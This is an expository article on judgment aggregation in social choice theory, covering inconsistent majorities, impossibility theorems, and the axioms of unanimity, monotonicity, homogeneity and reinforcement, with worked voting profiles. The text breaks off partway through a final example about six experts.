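# Unanimity, monotonicity, homogeneity and reinforcement in judgment aggregation

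## Judgment aggregation and inconsistent majorities

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on logically connected propositions into one consistent set. It is a branch of social choice theory, which also covers voting, and it applies to courts with several judges, expert panels, committees and electorates. Its starting point is the problem that a group taking majority votes on one proposition at a time can end up with a contradiction that none of its members believes.

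Three voters are enough to produce an inconsistent majority. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives the example of three climate experts who judge three propositions about the year 2050. The first, p, is "the greenhouse gas concentration will exceed 650 parts per million", and the second, q, is "the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free". The third is the conditional "if p then q", which in standard logic is false only when p is true and q is false.

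| | p | if p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Expert 2 | yes | no | no |
| Expert 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each expert is consistent. The second expects the concentration to pass the threshold and the ice to survive, and so has to reject the conditional. The third expects the concentration not to pass the threshold and the ice to survive, and so can accept the conditional. Yet two of the three accept p, two accept "if p then q", and two reject q, although q follows from p and "if p then q". The inconsistency does not depend on the subject matter. In *The theory of judgment aggregation*, List (2009) gives an example with the same pattern of votes, in which a government is deciding whether it can afford a budget deficit and whether to spend more on health care.

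### The model

An *issue* is a proposition together with its negation, and the *agenda* is the finite list of issues the group must decide. The experts' agenda has three issues. Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways, but only four are logically possible, because the truth or falsity of p and q settles the conditional. These four are the three sets of answers in the table and "no, yes, yes".

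Judgments can be restricted by more than logic. The case that started the modern literature, from the legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, concerns three judges who must say whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant owes damages. Pure logic does not link these three statements, but contract law makes damages due exactly when there was both a valid contract and a breach. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, models this in two ways: the judges can vote on the legal rule as a fourth issue, or they can take it for granted. In the second case the rule is a *constraint*, a fixed formula that every voter and the group must respect. A *feasible judgment set* gives a yes or no on every issue and respects both logic and any constraint.

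A *profile* is the list of the voters' feasible judgment sets. The *support* of a proposition is the number of voters who accept it. Its *margin* is its support minus the number of voters who reject it, so a proposition with support k among n voters has margin 2k − n. In the experts' profile, p has support 2 and margin 1, while q has support 1 and margin −1. The *majority set* of a profile P, written m(P), contains every proposition, negations included, that more than half of the voters accept. The experts' majority set consists of p, "if p then q" and not-q. If the number of voters is even, an issue may be tied, and the majority set contains neither side.

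The experts' majority set is also a *minimal inconsistent set*, which means that its members cannot all hold together, but they can once any one of them is dropped. List reports that inconsistent majorities can arise whenever the agenda has a minimal inconsistent set with three or more members. If a, b and c are three members of such a set, one voter can accept everything in it except a, another everything except b, and a third everything except c. Each voter is consistent because the set is minimal, and at least two of the three voters accept each member of the set.

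Majority judgments are always consistent if every minimal inconsistent set has at most two members. If more than half of the voters accepted each of two contradictory propositions, at least one voter would accept both, which no feasible judgment set allows.

An *aggregation rule* F takes any profile P and returns F(P), a collection of one or more feasible judgment sets. Most of the older theorems assume a single output, and Endriss (2016) notes in *Judgment Aggregation* that rules with several outputs have been studied less often. Rules may return several sets because votes can tie. If two voters both accept p but disagree on an unrelated q, the majority set contains only p and can be completed with either q or ¬q.

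In the experts' profile, every issue is decided two to one, but three consistent judgment sets are tied, because reversing any one of the three majority verdicts restores consistency. These three sets are the experts' own judgment sets. A group that needs a single answer must choose among them using something other than the vote counts, such as an order of importance among the issues or a senior expert, and it can add this tie-breaking procedure afterwards. Multiple outputs complicate the axioms, since "the group accepts p" can now mean that p is in every output or only that it is in some output.

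### Rankings as a special case

A ranking of candidates is also a set of yes-or-no judgments, one for each pair of candidates. These issues, with transitivity as the constraint, form the *preference agenda*. For candidates a, b and c, the issues are "a is ranked above b", "b is ranked above c" and "a is ranked above c", and answering no to the first means ranking b above a. Transitivity requires anyone who ranks a above b and b above c to rank a above c. Six of the eight possible combinations of answers are rankings, and the other two are cycles. With four candidates there are six issues, 64 combinations and 24 rankings.

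Endriss uses it to reproduce the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet found in the eighteenth century. Ann ranks the candidates a, b, c; Bob ranks them c, a, b; and Chloé ranks them b, c, a. On the three issues, Ann answers yes, yes, yes; Bob answers yes, no, no; and Chloé answers no, yes, no. The climate experts gave the same answers. The majority puts a above b, b above c, and c above a.

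Any judgment aggregation rule therefore gives a method for combining rankings, and choosing the top-ranked candidate turns that method into a voting rule. Mongin also matches unanimity in judgment aggregation with the Pareto principle from voting theory (if everyone prefers x to y, so does the group), and the independence condition with Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (the group's ranking of two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two).

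A rule that violates an axiom on some profile of rankings also violates the general axiom, because rankings are one kind of judgment set. However, a rule proven to satisfy an axiom for rankings may still violate it for other agendas. For example, one extension of the Borda count, a voting method based on points, lacks some properties that the Borda count has.

Some elections need only a winner, not a full ranking. For these, *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2018) keeps the same issues but replaces transitivity with the looser constraint that some candidate must be above all the others. With four candidates, this constraint allows 32 of the 64 combinations.

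### Majority preservation

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats each rival in a head-to-head majority vote. Condorcet consistency is a standard requirement that a voting rule elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The counterpart in judgment aggregation is *majority preservation*. A rule is majority-preserving if, whenever the majority set is consistent, it returns exactly the feasible judgment sets that contain the majority set. With an odd number of voters, the only such set is the majority set itself.

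In an election, the effect of majority preservation depends on the constraint. Suppose majorities prefer d to each of a, b and c, while a, b and c form a cycle among themselves. Under transitivity, the majority set is inconsistent, so majority preservation requires nothing, even though d is a Condorcet winner. Under the looser constraint, the majority set is feasible and the rule must return it. Lang and colleagues point out that this is slightly stronger than Condorcet consistency, because the rule must also follow the majority on pairs of losing candidates.

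In *The Condorcet set*, Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2014) compare majority preservation with the weaker principle that a complete judgment set held by more than half of the voters should be the outcome. In their example, 20% of voters want no inheritance tax, 35% want a rate of 10%, and 45% want a rate of 50%. No view has a majority, so the weaker principle does not apply. But 80% want a rate of at least 10%, and 55% oppose a rate of 50%. These majority judgments are consistent, so majority preservation selects the 10% rate. Majorities on a scale like this one can never conflict, because its minimal inconsistent sets have only two members, such as "at least 50%" and "not at least 10%".

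The argument for majority preservation is that when the majority verdicts are consistent with one another, the group does not need to overrule any of them to be consistent. One objection is that the principle takes account only of which side is larger. If 51 voters agree on every issue and the other 49 take the opposite side on every issue, the 51 win on all of them. Nehring and colleagues accept that even their weaker principle allows no compromise in such a case. They present both principles as an account of what majority rule means, and leave the question of whether a group should follow majority rule to political philosophy.

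### A profile of seventeen voters

Majority preservation does not restrict a rule's output when the majority set is inconsistent, and most differences between rules appear in those cases. Lang and colleagues use one such profile as a running example. Its agenda has five issues: "p and r", "p and s", q, "p and q", and t. The voters do not judge p, r or s separately. The only constraint is logical consistency, which leaves 18 of the 32 combinations of answers feasible.

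| Voters | p and r | p and s | q | p and q | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 voters | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 voters | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 7 voters | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Support | 10 | 10 | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Margin | 3 | 3 | 9 | −5 | 3 |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The majority accepts "p and r" and q, which together imply "p and q", but 11 of the 17 voters reject "p and q". The majority also accepts "p and s", which leads to the same conflict. The majority set therefore has two minimal inconsistent subsets. One consists of "p and r", q and the negation of "p and q", and the other has "p and s" in place of "p and r". The issue t has no logical connection with the other issues.

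There are three ways to restore consistency while giving up as little as possible, in the sense that no abandoned majority verdict could be put back:

- accept "p and q", against 11 voters;
- reject q, against 13 voters;
- reject both "p and r" and "p and s", each against 10 voters.

The last option overrules two majorities where the others overrule one, but those two are the narrowest in the conflict. Reasonable rules differ on whether one large majority should outweigh two small ones, and many of them give different results on this profile. The profile also shows whether a rule lets the conflict affect its decision on t. One rule leaves t undecided, although 10 voters accept t and t has no part in the conflict.

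### From impossibility theorems to concrete rules

For its first decade the field was mainly concerned with proving that good rules do not exist. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved the first theorem of this kind. It covers any agenda that contains two basic propositions p and q along with "p and q", "p or q" or "if p then q". No rule with a single output can meet four conditions on such an agenda:

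- it accepts every profile of feasible judgment sets;
- its output is always complete and consistent;
- it gives all voters equal weight;
- it decides each proposition by looking only at the votes on that proposition, and uses the same criterion for all of them. This condition is *systematicity*.

The climate experts' table proves the result for three voters. Under the last two conditions, whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many voters support it. The propositions p, "if p then q" and not-q have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or none. All three together are inconsistent. If the group accepts none, completeness forces it to accept not-p, the negation of "if p then q", and q, which is also inconsistent because the conditional can be false only when p is true. Larger odd groups need a larger profile of the same type. For an even group, it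 is enough to split the voters equally on p. The rule must then treat p and not-p alike, but it cannot accept both or neither.

Later theorems dropped the assumptions of equal weights and a common criterion. They kept *independence*, the part of systematicity under which the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition. In the version that Mongin calls canonical, a chain of conditional entailments must lead from any proposition on the agenda to any other, and the agenda must meet one further technical condition. On such an agenda, any rule that satisfies independence, respects unanimous judgments, and always gives complete and consistent output is a dictatorship, meaning that it copies one fixed voter. Arrow's impossibility theorem for strict rankings follows as a special case. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) extends this line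 of work to modal propositions, such as claims about what is possible or necessary.

How much these theorems rule out depends on how firmly one holds to independence. In its favor, Mongin cites the argument that independence stops whoever sets the agenda from changing the verdict on one proposition by adding or removing others. But independence also prevents a rule from using the logical links between issues to settle a conflict, and those links cause the conflict. Nehring and colleagues respond to the pessimistic reading by arguing that inconsistent majorities need not make majority rule incoherent. One can still look for the feasible judgment sets that are most defensible from a majoritarian point of view.

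Without independence there are many rules to choose from, and the task becomes comparing them. Slavkovik (2016) observes in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* that researchers had developed very few rules until shortly before then. Lang and colleagues compare ten rules and sort the axioms using a method from voting theory. All ten satisfy weak axioms such as equal treatment of voters, and none satisfies independence, which is much stronger. The informative axioms are those that only some rules satisfy, such as majority preservation, which seven of the ten satisfy.

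Four more properties come from voting theory. Unanimity requires the group to accept any proposition that every voter accepts. Monotonicity requires that a proposition the group accepts stays accepted if it gains a supporter. Homogeneity means that copying the whole electorate any number of times doesn't change the outcome. Reinforcement requires that if two groups have some outcomes in common, the merged group has exactly those outcomes.

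## Unanimity and monotonicity: what they require and why

Unanimity came into judgment aggregation from the Pareto condition in Arrow's theorem. For rankings, independence alone does not lead to dictatorship, so Arrow added the Pareto condition. Robert Wilson's later version of the theorem drops this condition, but has to assume that the rule does not reverse one voter's strict preferences. The early theorems on judgment aggregation seemed not to need unanimity, because they derived dictatorship from independence for every rule that is not constant. Mongin (2008), in *Factoring out the impossibility of logical aggregation*, explained the difference. Independence for compound propositions such as "p or q" is much stronger than independence for atomic propositions, which contain no logical connectives. When he required independence only for atomic propositions, he needed unanimity as well to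 reach dictatorship. He considers this restricted independence defensible, so he blames unanimity for the result.

### Agreement on everything and agreement on one proposition

Two conditions are called unanimity. Christian List and Clemens Puppe use the weaker one, which requires that if every voter submits the same judgment set, that set is the only output. Franz Dietrich and Christian List use a stronger one, which requires the group to accept a proposition p if every voter accepts p, however much the voters disagree about everything else. Slavkovik treats agreement on a whole judgment set as clearly binding and doubts only whether agreement on a single proposition is.

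For rules with a single output, the condition on single propositions implies the condition on whole sets, since it applies to each member of the shared set. The converse also requires independence. Suppose every voter accepts p, and compare this profile with one in which all voters submit the same set containing p. The group accepts p in the second profile by the condition on whole sets. The votes on p are the same in both profiles, so under independence the group must accept p in the first as well. List uses this step in his proof of a dictatorship theorem. Without independence, a rule can satisfy the condition on whole sets and still fail to accept a proposition that every voter accepts.

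The condition on single propositions splits again when a rule can return several tied sets. In Lang and colleagues' terms, *weak unanimity* requires that a proposition accepted by every voter is in at least one output set, and *strong unanimity* requires that it is in all of them. A rule that always returns every feasible set passes the weak form. If all voters accept p, then any voter's own judgment set is feasible and contains p, so it is among the outputs. The same rule fails the strong form and the condition on whole sets, because even when all voters submit the same judgment set, it returns every other feasible set too.

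Another limitation of weak unanimity is that it applies to one proposition at a time. If all voters accept both p and q, a rule may return one set with p but not q and another with q but not p. The group then has to give up one of its unanimous judgments to break the tie. Strong unanimity ensures that the group keeps both, however it breaks the tie.

### The conditional example

Keeping a unanimous judgment can require a group to overrule many majorities. Lang and colleagues use a profile of three voters who all accept p:

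| | p | if p then q or r | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Voter 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Voter 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| Support | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Margin | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | no |

The voters could be three engineers who agree that a river will flood. The conditional is "if the river floods, the road or the railway to the town will be cut". The first engineer expects the flood to cut only the road, the second expects it to cut only the railway, and the third expects both to stay open. Majorities hold that the river will flood, that a flood would cut the road or the railway, that the road will stay open, and that the railway will stay open. These four verdicts form a minimal inconsistent set.

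The agenda can contain further copies of the last three issues, one for each additional town, with the same pattern of votes. Lang and colleagues use three copies, which gives ten issues. With k copies, a group that accepts p must overrule at least one two-to-one majority in every copy, so at least k in total. A group that rejects p overrules only one majority, the unanimous one for p. All the other majorities can stand because a conditional is true whenever its first part is false.

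With one copy, keeping p and rejecting p each overrule one majority. With two or more, keeping p overrules more majorities than rejecting it. With k copies, the margins of the overruled majorities add up to k if the group keeps p and to 3 if it rejects p. Keeping p therefore overrules a smaller total margin with one or two copies, the options tie at three, and rejecting p overrules a smaller total margin with four or more.

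One argument for rejecting p when k is large is that, if majority judgments are a sign of the truth, every town adds evidence that the river will not flood. But no engineer believes that it will not flood. And k depends on how many questions someone put on the list, so an organizer could reverse the group's forecast of a flood by adding towns, without changing any engineer's mind.

### Agreement for different reasons

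Another objection to unanimity concerns cases where people accept the same proposition for conflicting reasons. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, describes a court in which the defendant owes damages if and only if three premises hold: the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent, and thereby caused the harm.

| | Duty | Negligence | Causation | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
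| Judge 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the panel votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, it awards damages that all three judges would deny. Respecting the unanimous judgment requires a smaller departure from the majority judgments here than in the conditional example, since the panel need only overrule one two-to-one majority. But the votes don't show which one to overrule, so the panel would have to deny damages without being able to say which premise failed.

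Slavkovik gives a similar example with "or". Three voters reject p, and each accepts a different one of q, r and s, so all of them accept "p or q or r or s". A majority rejects each of the four parts. A group that votes on the parts therefore rejects p, as every voter does, but also rejects the disjunction, which every voter accepts. Slavkovik questions whether the two unanimous judgments deserve the same protection, since the disjunction depends on the other issues.

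Nehring's own answer depends on what stake the voters have in the decision. Suppose two partners will share the profits of an investment that returns ten times the outlay if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. The investment is worth making if the chance of success is above 10%. One partner gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9% and wants to decline. But averaging their estimates gives 50% for each event and 25% for success, which clearly favors investing.

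Nehring assumes that the partners know each other's estimates and still disagree, so they have nothing more to learn from each other. He thinks they should decline, and that overriding them would be paternalism. He gives two arguments against such paternalism. The "pluralist" defense is that rational people with the same information can hold different probabilities, so their disagreement doesn't prove that either is mistaken. The "liberal" defense is that people are entitled to make mistakes in their own affairs. A group may sometimes need shared reasons to justify overruling a majority in favor of a minority, but when everyone wants the same outcome there is no minority to protect.

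He reaches the opposite conclusion if the two are trustees investing for a child. Their preferences then have no weight of their own, and their judgments matter only as evidence about what is best for the child. If the premises are independent of one another, a judgment on the conclusion adds no evidence beyond the judgments on the premises. In the court case, suppose two judges accepted all three premises and one rejected all three. Each premise would have the same two-to-one majority as before, but the vote on damages would be two to one in favor instead of unanimous against. The unanimity comes entirely from how the votes on the premises are distributed across the judges, and Nehring argues that this should not matter when the premises are independent.

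Nehring acknowledges a difficulty with this position. Either trustee acting alone would be right to decline, yet the two together should invest, even though neither has learned anything new. He responds that the group's belief belongs to the group and need not be the right belief for any member. Anyone who doubts that groups have such beliefs has a reason to keep unanimity even for trustees and judges.

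Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, makes a more general case against the Pareto principle. He calls agreement *spurious* when people share a preference but not their reasons for it. His argument has three premises. An observer who ranks one option above another on society's behalf needs a reason to do so. The fact that people prefer an option is not by itself such a reason. And the observer may draw only on people's preferences and their reasons for them. So when those reasons conflict, the observer has no basis for ranking the options.

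His example is a poor country deciding whether to let an international organization build a bridge to a rich neighbor. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away a backward way of life. The others want it because they expect little traffic, which would make life slightly more convenient without changing how they live. The two groups disagree about both what will happen and what would be good, yet these disagreements offset each other and everyone favors the bridge. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

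Mongin's argument removes a reason to follow a unanimous judgment but gives no reason to go against it. He says himself that the observer is left with no determinate answer. In the court case, the argument would show that the judges' agreement does not bind the panel. A reason to award damages has to come from elsewhere, such as Nehring's claim that the evidence lies in the premises.

What counts as spurious also depends on how finely one describes people's reasons, as Mongin concedes. In judgment aggregation, the agenda limits which reasons the voters can express. Mongin notes in his 2008 paper that the logical language cannot state the reasons for an atomic proposition. The objection therefore applies most clearly to compound propositions and to conclusions like "damages are due". It has less force in the conditional example, where p is atomic and the engineers disagree about the consequences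 of a flood, not about the grounds for expecting one. To defend overruling p, one needs Nehring's broader claim that judgments on related issues can count as evidence against a unanimous judgment.

Mongin has another example, in which unanimous agreement can be evidence that the shared answer is wrong. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each is then asked whether the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew white thinks there is a 10% chance that the other did too, and answers no. Someone who drew black answers yes. An observer who hears two noes can infer that both drew white, so the number is even and both answers are wrong. If the two heard each other's answers, they would change their minds. The example therefore counts against unanimity for people who vote without discussion, but not necessarily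 for people who still agree after full discussion.

A middle position is to let the agreed decision stand and look for a way to justify it. In *Justifiable Group Choice*, Nehring and Puppe (2009) take the group's vote on the decision as given and ask which ways of combining judgments on the criteria are consistent with that vote. The panel in the court case could require unanimity to affirm a premise. It would then reject all three premises and deny damages without contradiction, but any judge could veto any premise.

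### Improvements and monotonicity

In voting theory, monotonicity requires that a winning candidate who moves up on one ballot, with everything else unchanged, still wins. Lang and colleagues adapt this to judgments. An *improvement* for p is a change in which one voter switches from rejecting p to accepting it, alters nothing else, and still has a feasible judgment set. A rule is *monotonic* if, whenever every output set contains p, every output set still contains p after an improvement for p.

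The reason for requiring monotonicity is that extra support for a view should not cause the group to abandon it. A rule that violates monotonicity can also give someone who supports p a reason to vote against p, which connects the axiom to strategic voting.

Monotonicity is defined for propositions that are in every output set, but it also implies that a proposition in at least one output set remains in at least one after an improvement. Suppose p is in at least one output set, and after an improvement for p it is in none. Every output set then contains not-p. Undoing the change is an improvement for not-p, so by monotonicity every output set of the original profile contains not-p, which contradicts the assumption. Monotonicity therefore needs no separate weak and strong forms.

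On the preference agenda, an improvement swaps two adjacent candidates on one ballot. They must be adjacent because if a voter ranks x above z and z above y, reversing only the judgment on x and y would produce a cycle. Moving a candidate from third place to first therefore takes two improvements, one for each rival the candidate passes.

For this reason the axiom for judgments is slightly weaker than the one for voting. Suppose there is a single voter, and the rule returns the ranking b, a, c for every ballot except b, c, a, for which it returns a, b, c. If the voter changes b, c, a to b, a, c, candidate a rises from last to second place on the ballot but falls from first to second in the output. The rule is still monotonic for judgments, because the voter newly accepted only "a above c", and a is above c in both outputs.

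On some issues no improvement is possible. In the court case, no judge can change only the judgment on damages, because the premises settle it. Monotonicity therefore places no direct restriction on how the panel decides about damages. On the agenda p, q and "p if and only if q", the feasible sets are "yes, yes, yes", "yes, no, no", "no, yes, no" and "no, no, yes". Any two of them differ on exactly two issues, so no voter can change just one judgment, and every rule on this agenda is monotonic.

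Unanimity alone allows some strange rules. With three voters, a group could accept a proposition exactly when an odd number of them accept it. On this agenda the output is always complete and consistent, and the rule respects unanimous judgments. But a proposition that passes with one supporter fails if it gains a second.

List's definition of monotonicity does exclude this rule. It requires p to stay accepted when one more person accepts p and the *other people's* judgment sets stay the same. The person who changes sides may also change other judgments. The difference matters for the impossibility theorems. The dictatorship theorem for independence and unanimity has a further technical condition, which excludes only agendas equivalent to ones whose only connectives are "not" and "if and only if". List reports that adding monotonicity in his sense makes this condition unnecessary.

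For rules that violate independence, List's version is too demanding. Consider five voters:

| | p | if p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 3 | yes | no | no |
| Voter 4 | no | yes | no |
| Voter 5, before | no | yes | yes |
| Voter 5, after | yes | no | no |
| Majority before | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority after | yes | yes | no |

Suppose the rule returns the feasible sets that keep as many majority verdicts as possible. Before the change, the majority verdicts are consistent and the group accepts p. Afterwards, p has four supporters instead of three, but the majority verdicts are the same inconsistent ones as in the climate experts example, so the same three feasible sets tie, and one of them rejects p. The conflict arose because voter 5 also changed sides on q and on the conditional, not because p gained support. The definition with improvements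 excludes such cases, and the rule satisfies it.

Nehring and Puppe combine monotonicity with independence in a single condition, under which an accepted proposition must stay accepted as long as it keeps all its supporters, whatever else the voters change. This condition implies unanimity on whole sets if every feasible set is the output for some profile. If a profile's output is J and all voters switch to J, each proposition in J keeps its supporters, so the output is still J. This argument doesn't hold for rules without independence, and several monotonic rules overrule unanimous judgments.

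### A test for monotonicity

Many rules rank the feasible sets based on the profile and return those at the top. Lang and colleagues prove a general test for such rules. For each profile P, let "J beats K at P" be a strict partial order on the feasible sets, meaning that it is transitive, no set beats itself, and some pairs may be unranked. The rule returns every set that no other set beats.

Let P′ be an improvement of P for the proposition p, and suppose that J beats K at P. The test requires J still to beat K at P′ in two cases:

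- both sets contain p, or neither does;
- J contains p and K does not.

The improvement may therefore undo a comparison only where a set without p was beating a set with p. Any rule that meets this requirement for all improvements is monotonic.

To prove this, suppose every output set at P contains p, and let K be any feasible set that is not an output at P. Some set beats K. If another set beats that one, we can move up to it, and so on. There are finitely many feasible sets and the order is transitive, so this ends at an unbeaten set J that beats K. Because J is an output at P, it contains p. If K also contains p, the first case applies, and if it does not, the second case applies. Either way, J still beats K at P′, so K is not an output there. Every output at P′ was therefore already an output at P, so it contains p.

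The test is easy to apply to rules that score each feasible set and return the sets with the highest score. Such a rule passes if an improvement for p changes the score of every set containing p by one fixed amount, and the score of every other set by a fixed amount that is no larger.

The proof also shows that no new set enters the output, which is more than monotonicity requires. On the preference agenda, this stronger property implies the voting version of the axiom. If a is at the top of every output ranking and moves up on a ballot, each swap is an improvement for a proposition that all the output rankings contain, so a stays at the top of all of them. The one-voter rule above violates the voting version, so no ordering of the required kind can produce it. That rule is still monotonic, so a rule that fails the test may satisfy monotonicity, but showing this requires a separate proof.

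## Homogeneity and reinforcement: what they require and why

Homogeneity and reinforcement compare electorates of different sizes, so they only make sense for rules that accept any number of voters, whereas unanimity and monotonicity apply to a fixed group. Smith (1973), in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, asked for voting procedures that accept any number of voters when most work fixed the number in advance. Letting the number vary made it possible to state requirements about what happens when groups merge. Slavkovik pictures a profile as a table with a row for each voter and a column for each issue. Unanimity is then a condition on columns, while homogeneity and reinforcement concern dividing the table between rows.

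### Homogeneity

Let kP be the profile made up of k copies of P. A rule F is *homogeneous* if F(kP) = F(P) for every profile P and every positive whole number k. For example, if two voters hold one judgment set and a third holds another, the outcome must be the same as when 200 voters hold the first set and 100 hold the second.

Homogeneity reflects the idea that the output should depend on proportions of opinion rather than the number of voters. Suppose that F is homogeneous and also ignores the voters' names. Let P have n voters and Q have m, and let each judgment set have the same share of the voters in both. Then mP and nQ contain each judgment set equally often, so F(P) = F(mP) = F(nQ) = F(Q). The output therefore depends only on the shares. *The median rule in judgement aggregation* (Nehring and Pivato, 2018) builds this into its model by using profiles that record only the share of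 the electorate holding each judgment set. Such a model can also give some voters more weight, for instance because they have more expertise or a larger stake.

Any rule with an absolute threshold violates homogeneity. For example, if a committee accepts p only when the yes side leads by at least three votes, p fails by two votes to one but passes by six to three. Lang and colleagues require homogeneity for every k, but some authors require it only for k = 2. This is weaker because a rule could use one method when the number of voters is divisible by three and another method otherwise. Doubling the electorate would never change the method, but tripling it could.

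When votes are evidence, there is a case for letting the outcome depend on the number of votes as well as the proportions. Suppose the odds of p are 1 to 10 before anyone votes, and each voter independently judges p correctly with probability 2/3. Each vote for p then doubles the odds, and each vote against p halves them. A vote of 2 to 1 for p brings the odds to 2 to 10, so p is still probably false. A vote of 8 to 4 has the same proportions but brings the odds to 16 to 10, so p is probably true. If the initial odds are even, the proportions are enough, because the side with more votes is more probable whatever the size of the electorate.

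### Reinforcement

Let P and Q be the profiles of two separate groups, and P + Q the profile of the merged group. A rule F satisfies *reinforcement* if F(P + Q) = F(P) ∩ F(Q) whenever F(P) and F(Q) share at least one judgment set. Suppose a northern and a southern panel consider the same agenda, and the rule returns J and K for the northern panel and J and L for the southern one. Reinforcement requires the rule to return only J for the merged panel. If the two outputs share no judgment set, the axiom does not restrict the merged output.

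The main argument for reinforcement is that dividing the voters into groups should make no difference when every group reaches the same outcome. A rule that violates the axiom can produce the same outcome in every district of a country but a different one for the country as a whole. Whoever chooses between a district count and a national count can then affect the result.

Smith required that if two groups of voters each prefer candidate A to candidate B, the combined group should too. Smith showed that every procedure that meets this condition and treats the candidates alike is a point system or a generalized point system. In a point system, each position on a ballot is worth a fixed number of points. The generalized version also allows infinitesimal points, which matter only when ordinary points tie. Young worked with the version of the condition for sets of winners in *A Note on Preference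 Aggregation* (1974) and a 1975 paper. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) restates the 1975 theorem, which says that a *continuous* voting rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike satisfies reinforcement if and only if it elects the candidates with the most points in some point system. Continuous means that a large enough group outweighs any fixed smaller one, so the smaller group can only break ties. Some authors call reinforcement "consistency" or "separability". "Reinforcement monotonicity" is a different axiom.

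Reinforcement implies homogeneity, by induction on k. The claim F(kP) = F(P) is trivially true for k = 1. If it holds for some k, then kP and P have the same output, so the intersection of their outputs is F(P), which is never empty. By reinforcement, F((k + 1)P) = F(kP + P) = F(P). The copies are new people with the same judgments, so the argument assumes that the rule's output does not depend on who holds which judgments.

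The converse is false, since a rule can be homogeneous without satisfying reinforcement. One example is the rule that returns every judgment set that at least one voter submitted. Copying the electorate adds no new sets, so the rule is homogeneous. But if the northern voters submit J and K and the southern voters submit J and L, the rule returns J, K and L for the combined electorate, whereas reinforcement requires J alone.

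Brandt and colleagues split the axiom into two halves:

- *Subset-reinforcement*: every outcome that the two groups share is also an outcome of the merged group.
- *Superset-reinforcement*: if the two groups share any outcome, the merged group has no outcomes except shared ones.

The rule that returns all submitted sets satisfies subset-reinforcement but not superset-reinforcement. We get the opposite case if we take a rule that satisfies full reinforcement and use a fixed order of the judgment sets to break its ties whenever there are more than ten voters. If this rule returns both J and K for each of two groups of six, it returns only one of them for the merged group of twelve, which violates subset-reinforcement, but superset-reinforcement still holds. For rules that always return a single set, the two conditions are equivalent.

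The same two conditions appear in *belief merging*, a branch of artificial intelligence research that combines several agents' beliefs, written as logical formulas, into a single formula without a fixed agenda. The states of the world in which the resulting formula is true correspond to tied outcomes in judgment aggregation. Let Δ(E) be the merged beliefs of a group E. Postulate IC5, proposed by Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez, requires Δ(E₁) and Δ(E₂) together to imply the merged beliefs of the combined group, so any state that both groups leave open stays open. Their postulate IC6 requires the converse whenever Δ(E₁) and Δ(E₂) are compatible, so no other state is open.

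In *Belief Merging versus Judgment Aggregation*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2015) matched these postulates with conditions on judgment aggregation rules for agendas that list every complete description of the world as an issue. They were surprised that the field had not adopted the two conditions as standard.

### Rules that add up scores or distances

Many rules satisfy reinforcement for a simple reason. Suppose each voter gives every feasible judgment set a score that depends only on that set and the voter's own judgments, and the rule returns the sets with the highest total. Let S(J, P) be the total score of J in profile P, and let M(P) be the highest total in P. Merging two groups adds their totals:

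S(J, P + Q) = S(J, P) + S(J, Q) ≤ M(P) + M(Q).

A judgment set's total score in the merged group is at most the sum of the two groups' highest totals, and it reaches this limit exactly when the set has the highest total in both groups. If the groups share an outcome, at least one set reaches the limit, so the outcomes of the merged group are exactly the shared ones, as reinforcement requires. Lang and colleagues give this proof for scores and point out that it also works for every rule that minimizes a sum of distances to the voters' judgment sets, since a distance is a score with its sign reversed.

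The climate experts' agenda of p, "if p then q", and q provides an example. Suppose a northern panel has three experts who answer "yes, yes, yes" and two who answer "no, yes, no". A southern panel has three who answer "yes, no, no" and two who answer "no, yes, no". Let the distance between two judgment sets be the number of issues on which they differ. The table gives each feasible set's total distance to the experts' judgment sets.

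| Judgment set | North | South | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| yes, no, no | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| no, yes, no | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| no, yes, yes | 5 | 11 | 16 |

The lowest total is for "yes, yes, yes" in the north and "yes, no, no" in the south. The panels share no outcome, so reinforcement does not apply. The merged panel chooses "no, yes, no", rejecting p even though both separate panels accept it.

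### Propositions, winners and whole rankings

This reversal does not violate reinforcement, because the axiom applies only when two groups share a complete outcome, and the panels share only part of one. A stronger condition would require the merged group to accept any proposition that both groups accept. Everaere and colleagues state their conditions in this form, and Smith's condition about pairs of candidates is the counterpart for rankings.

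The stronger condition conflicts with majority rule. Suppose a rule always adopts a judgment set that more than half of the voters hold. Suppose also that there are six climate experts, two with each of the three judgment sets in the original example. We label them 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, after the original expert they agree with.

- Divide them into {1, 1, 3} and {2, 2, 3}. The outcomes are the judgment sets of experts 1 and 2, which both contain p.
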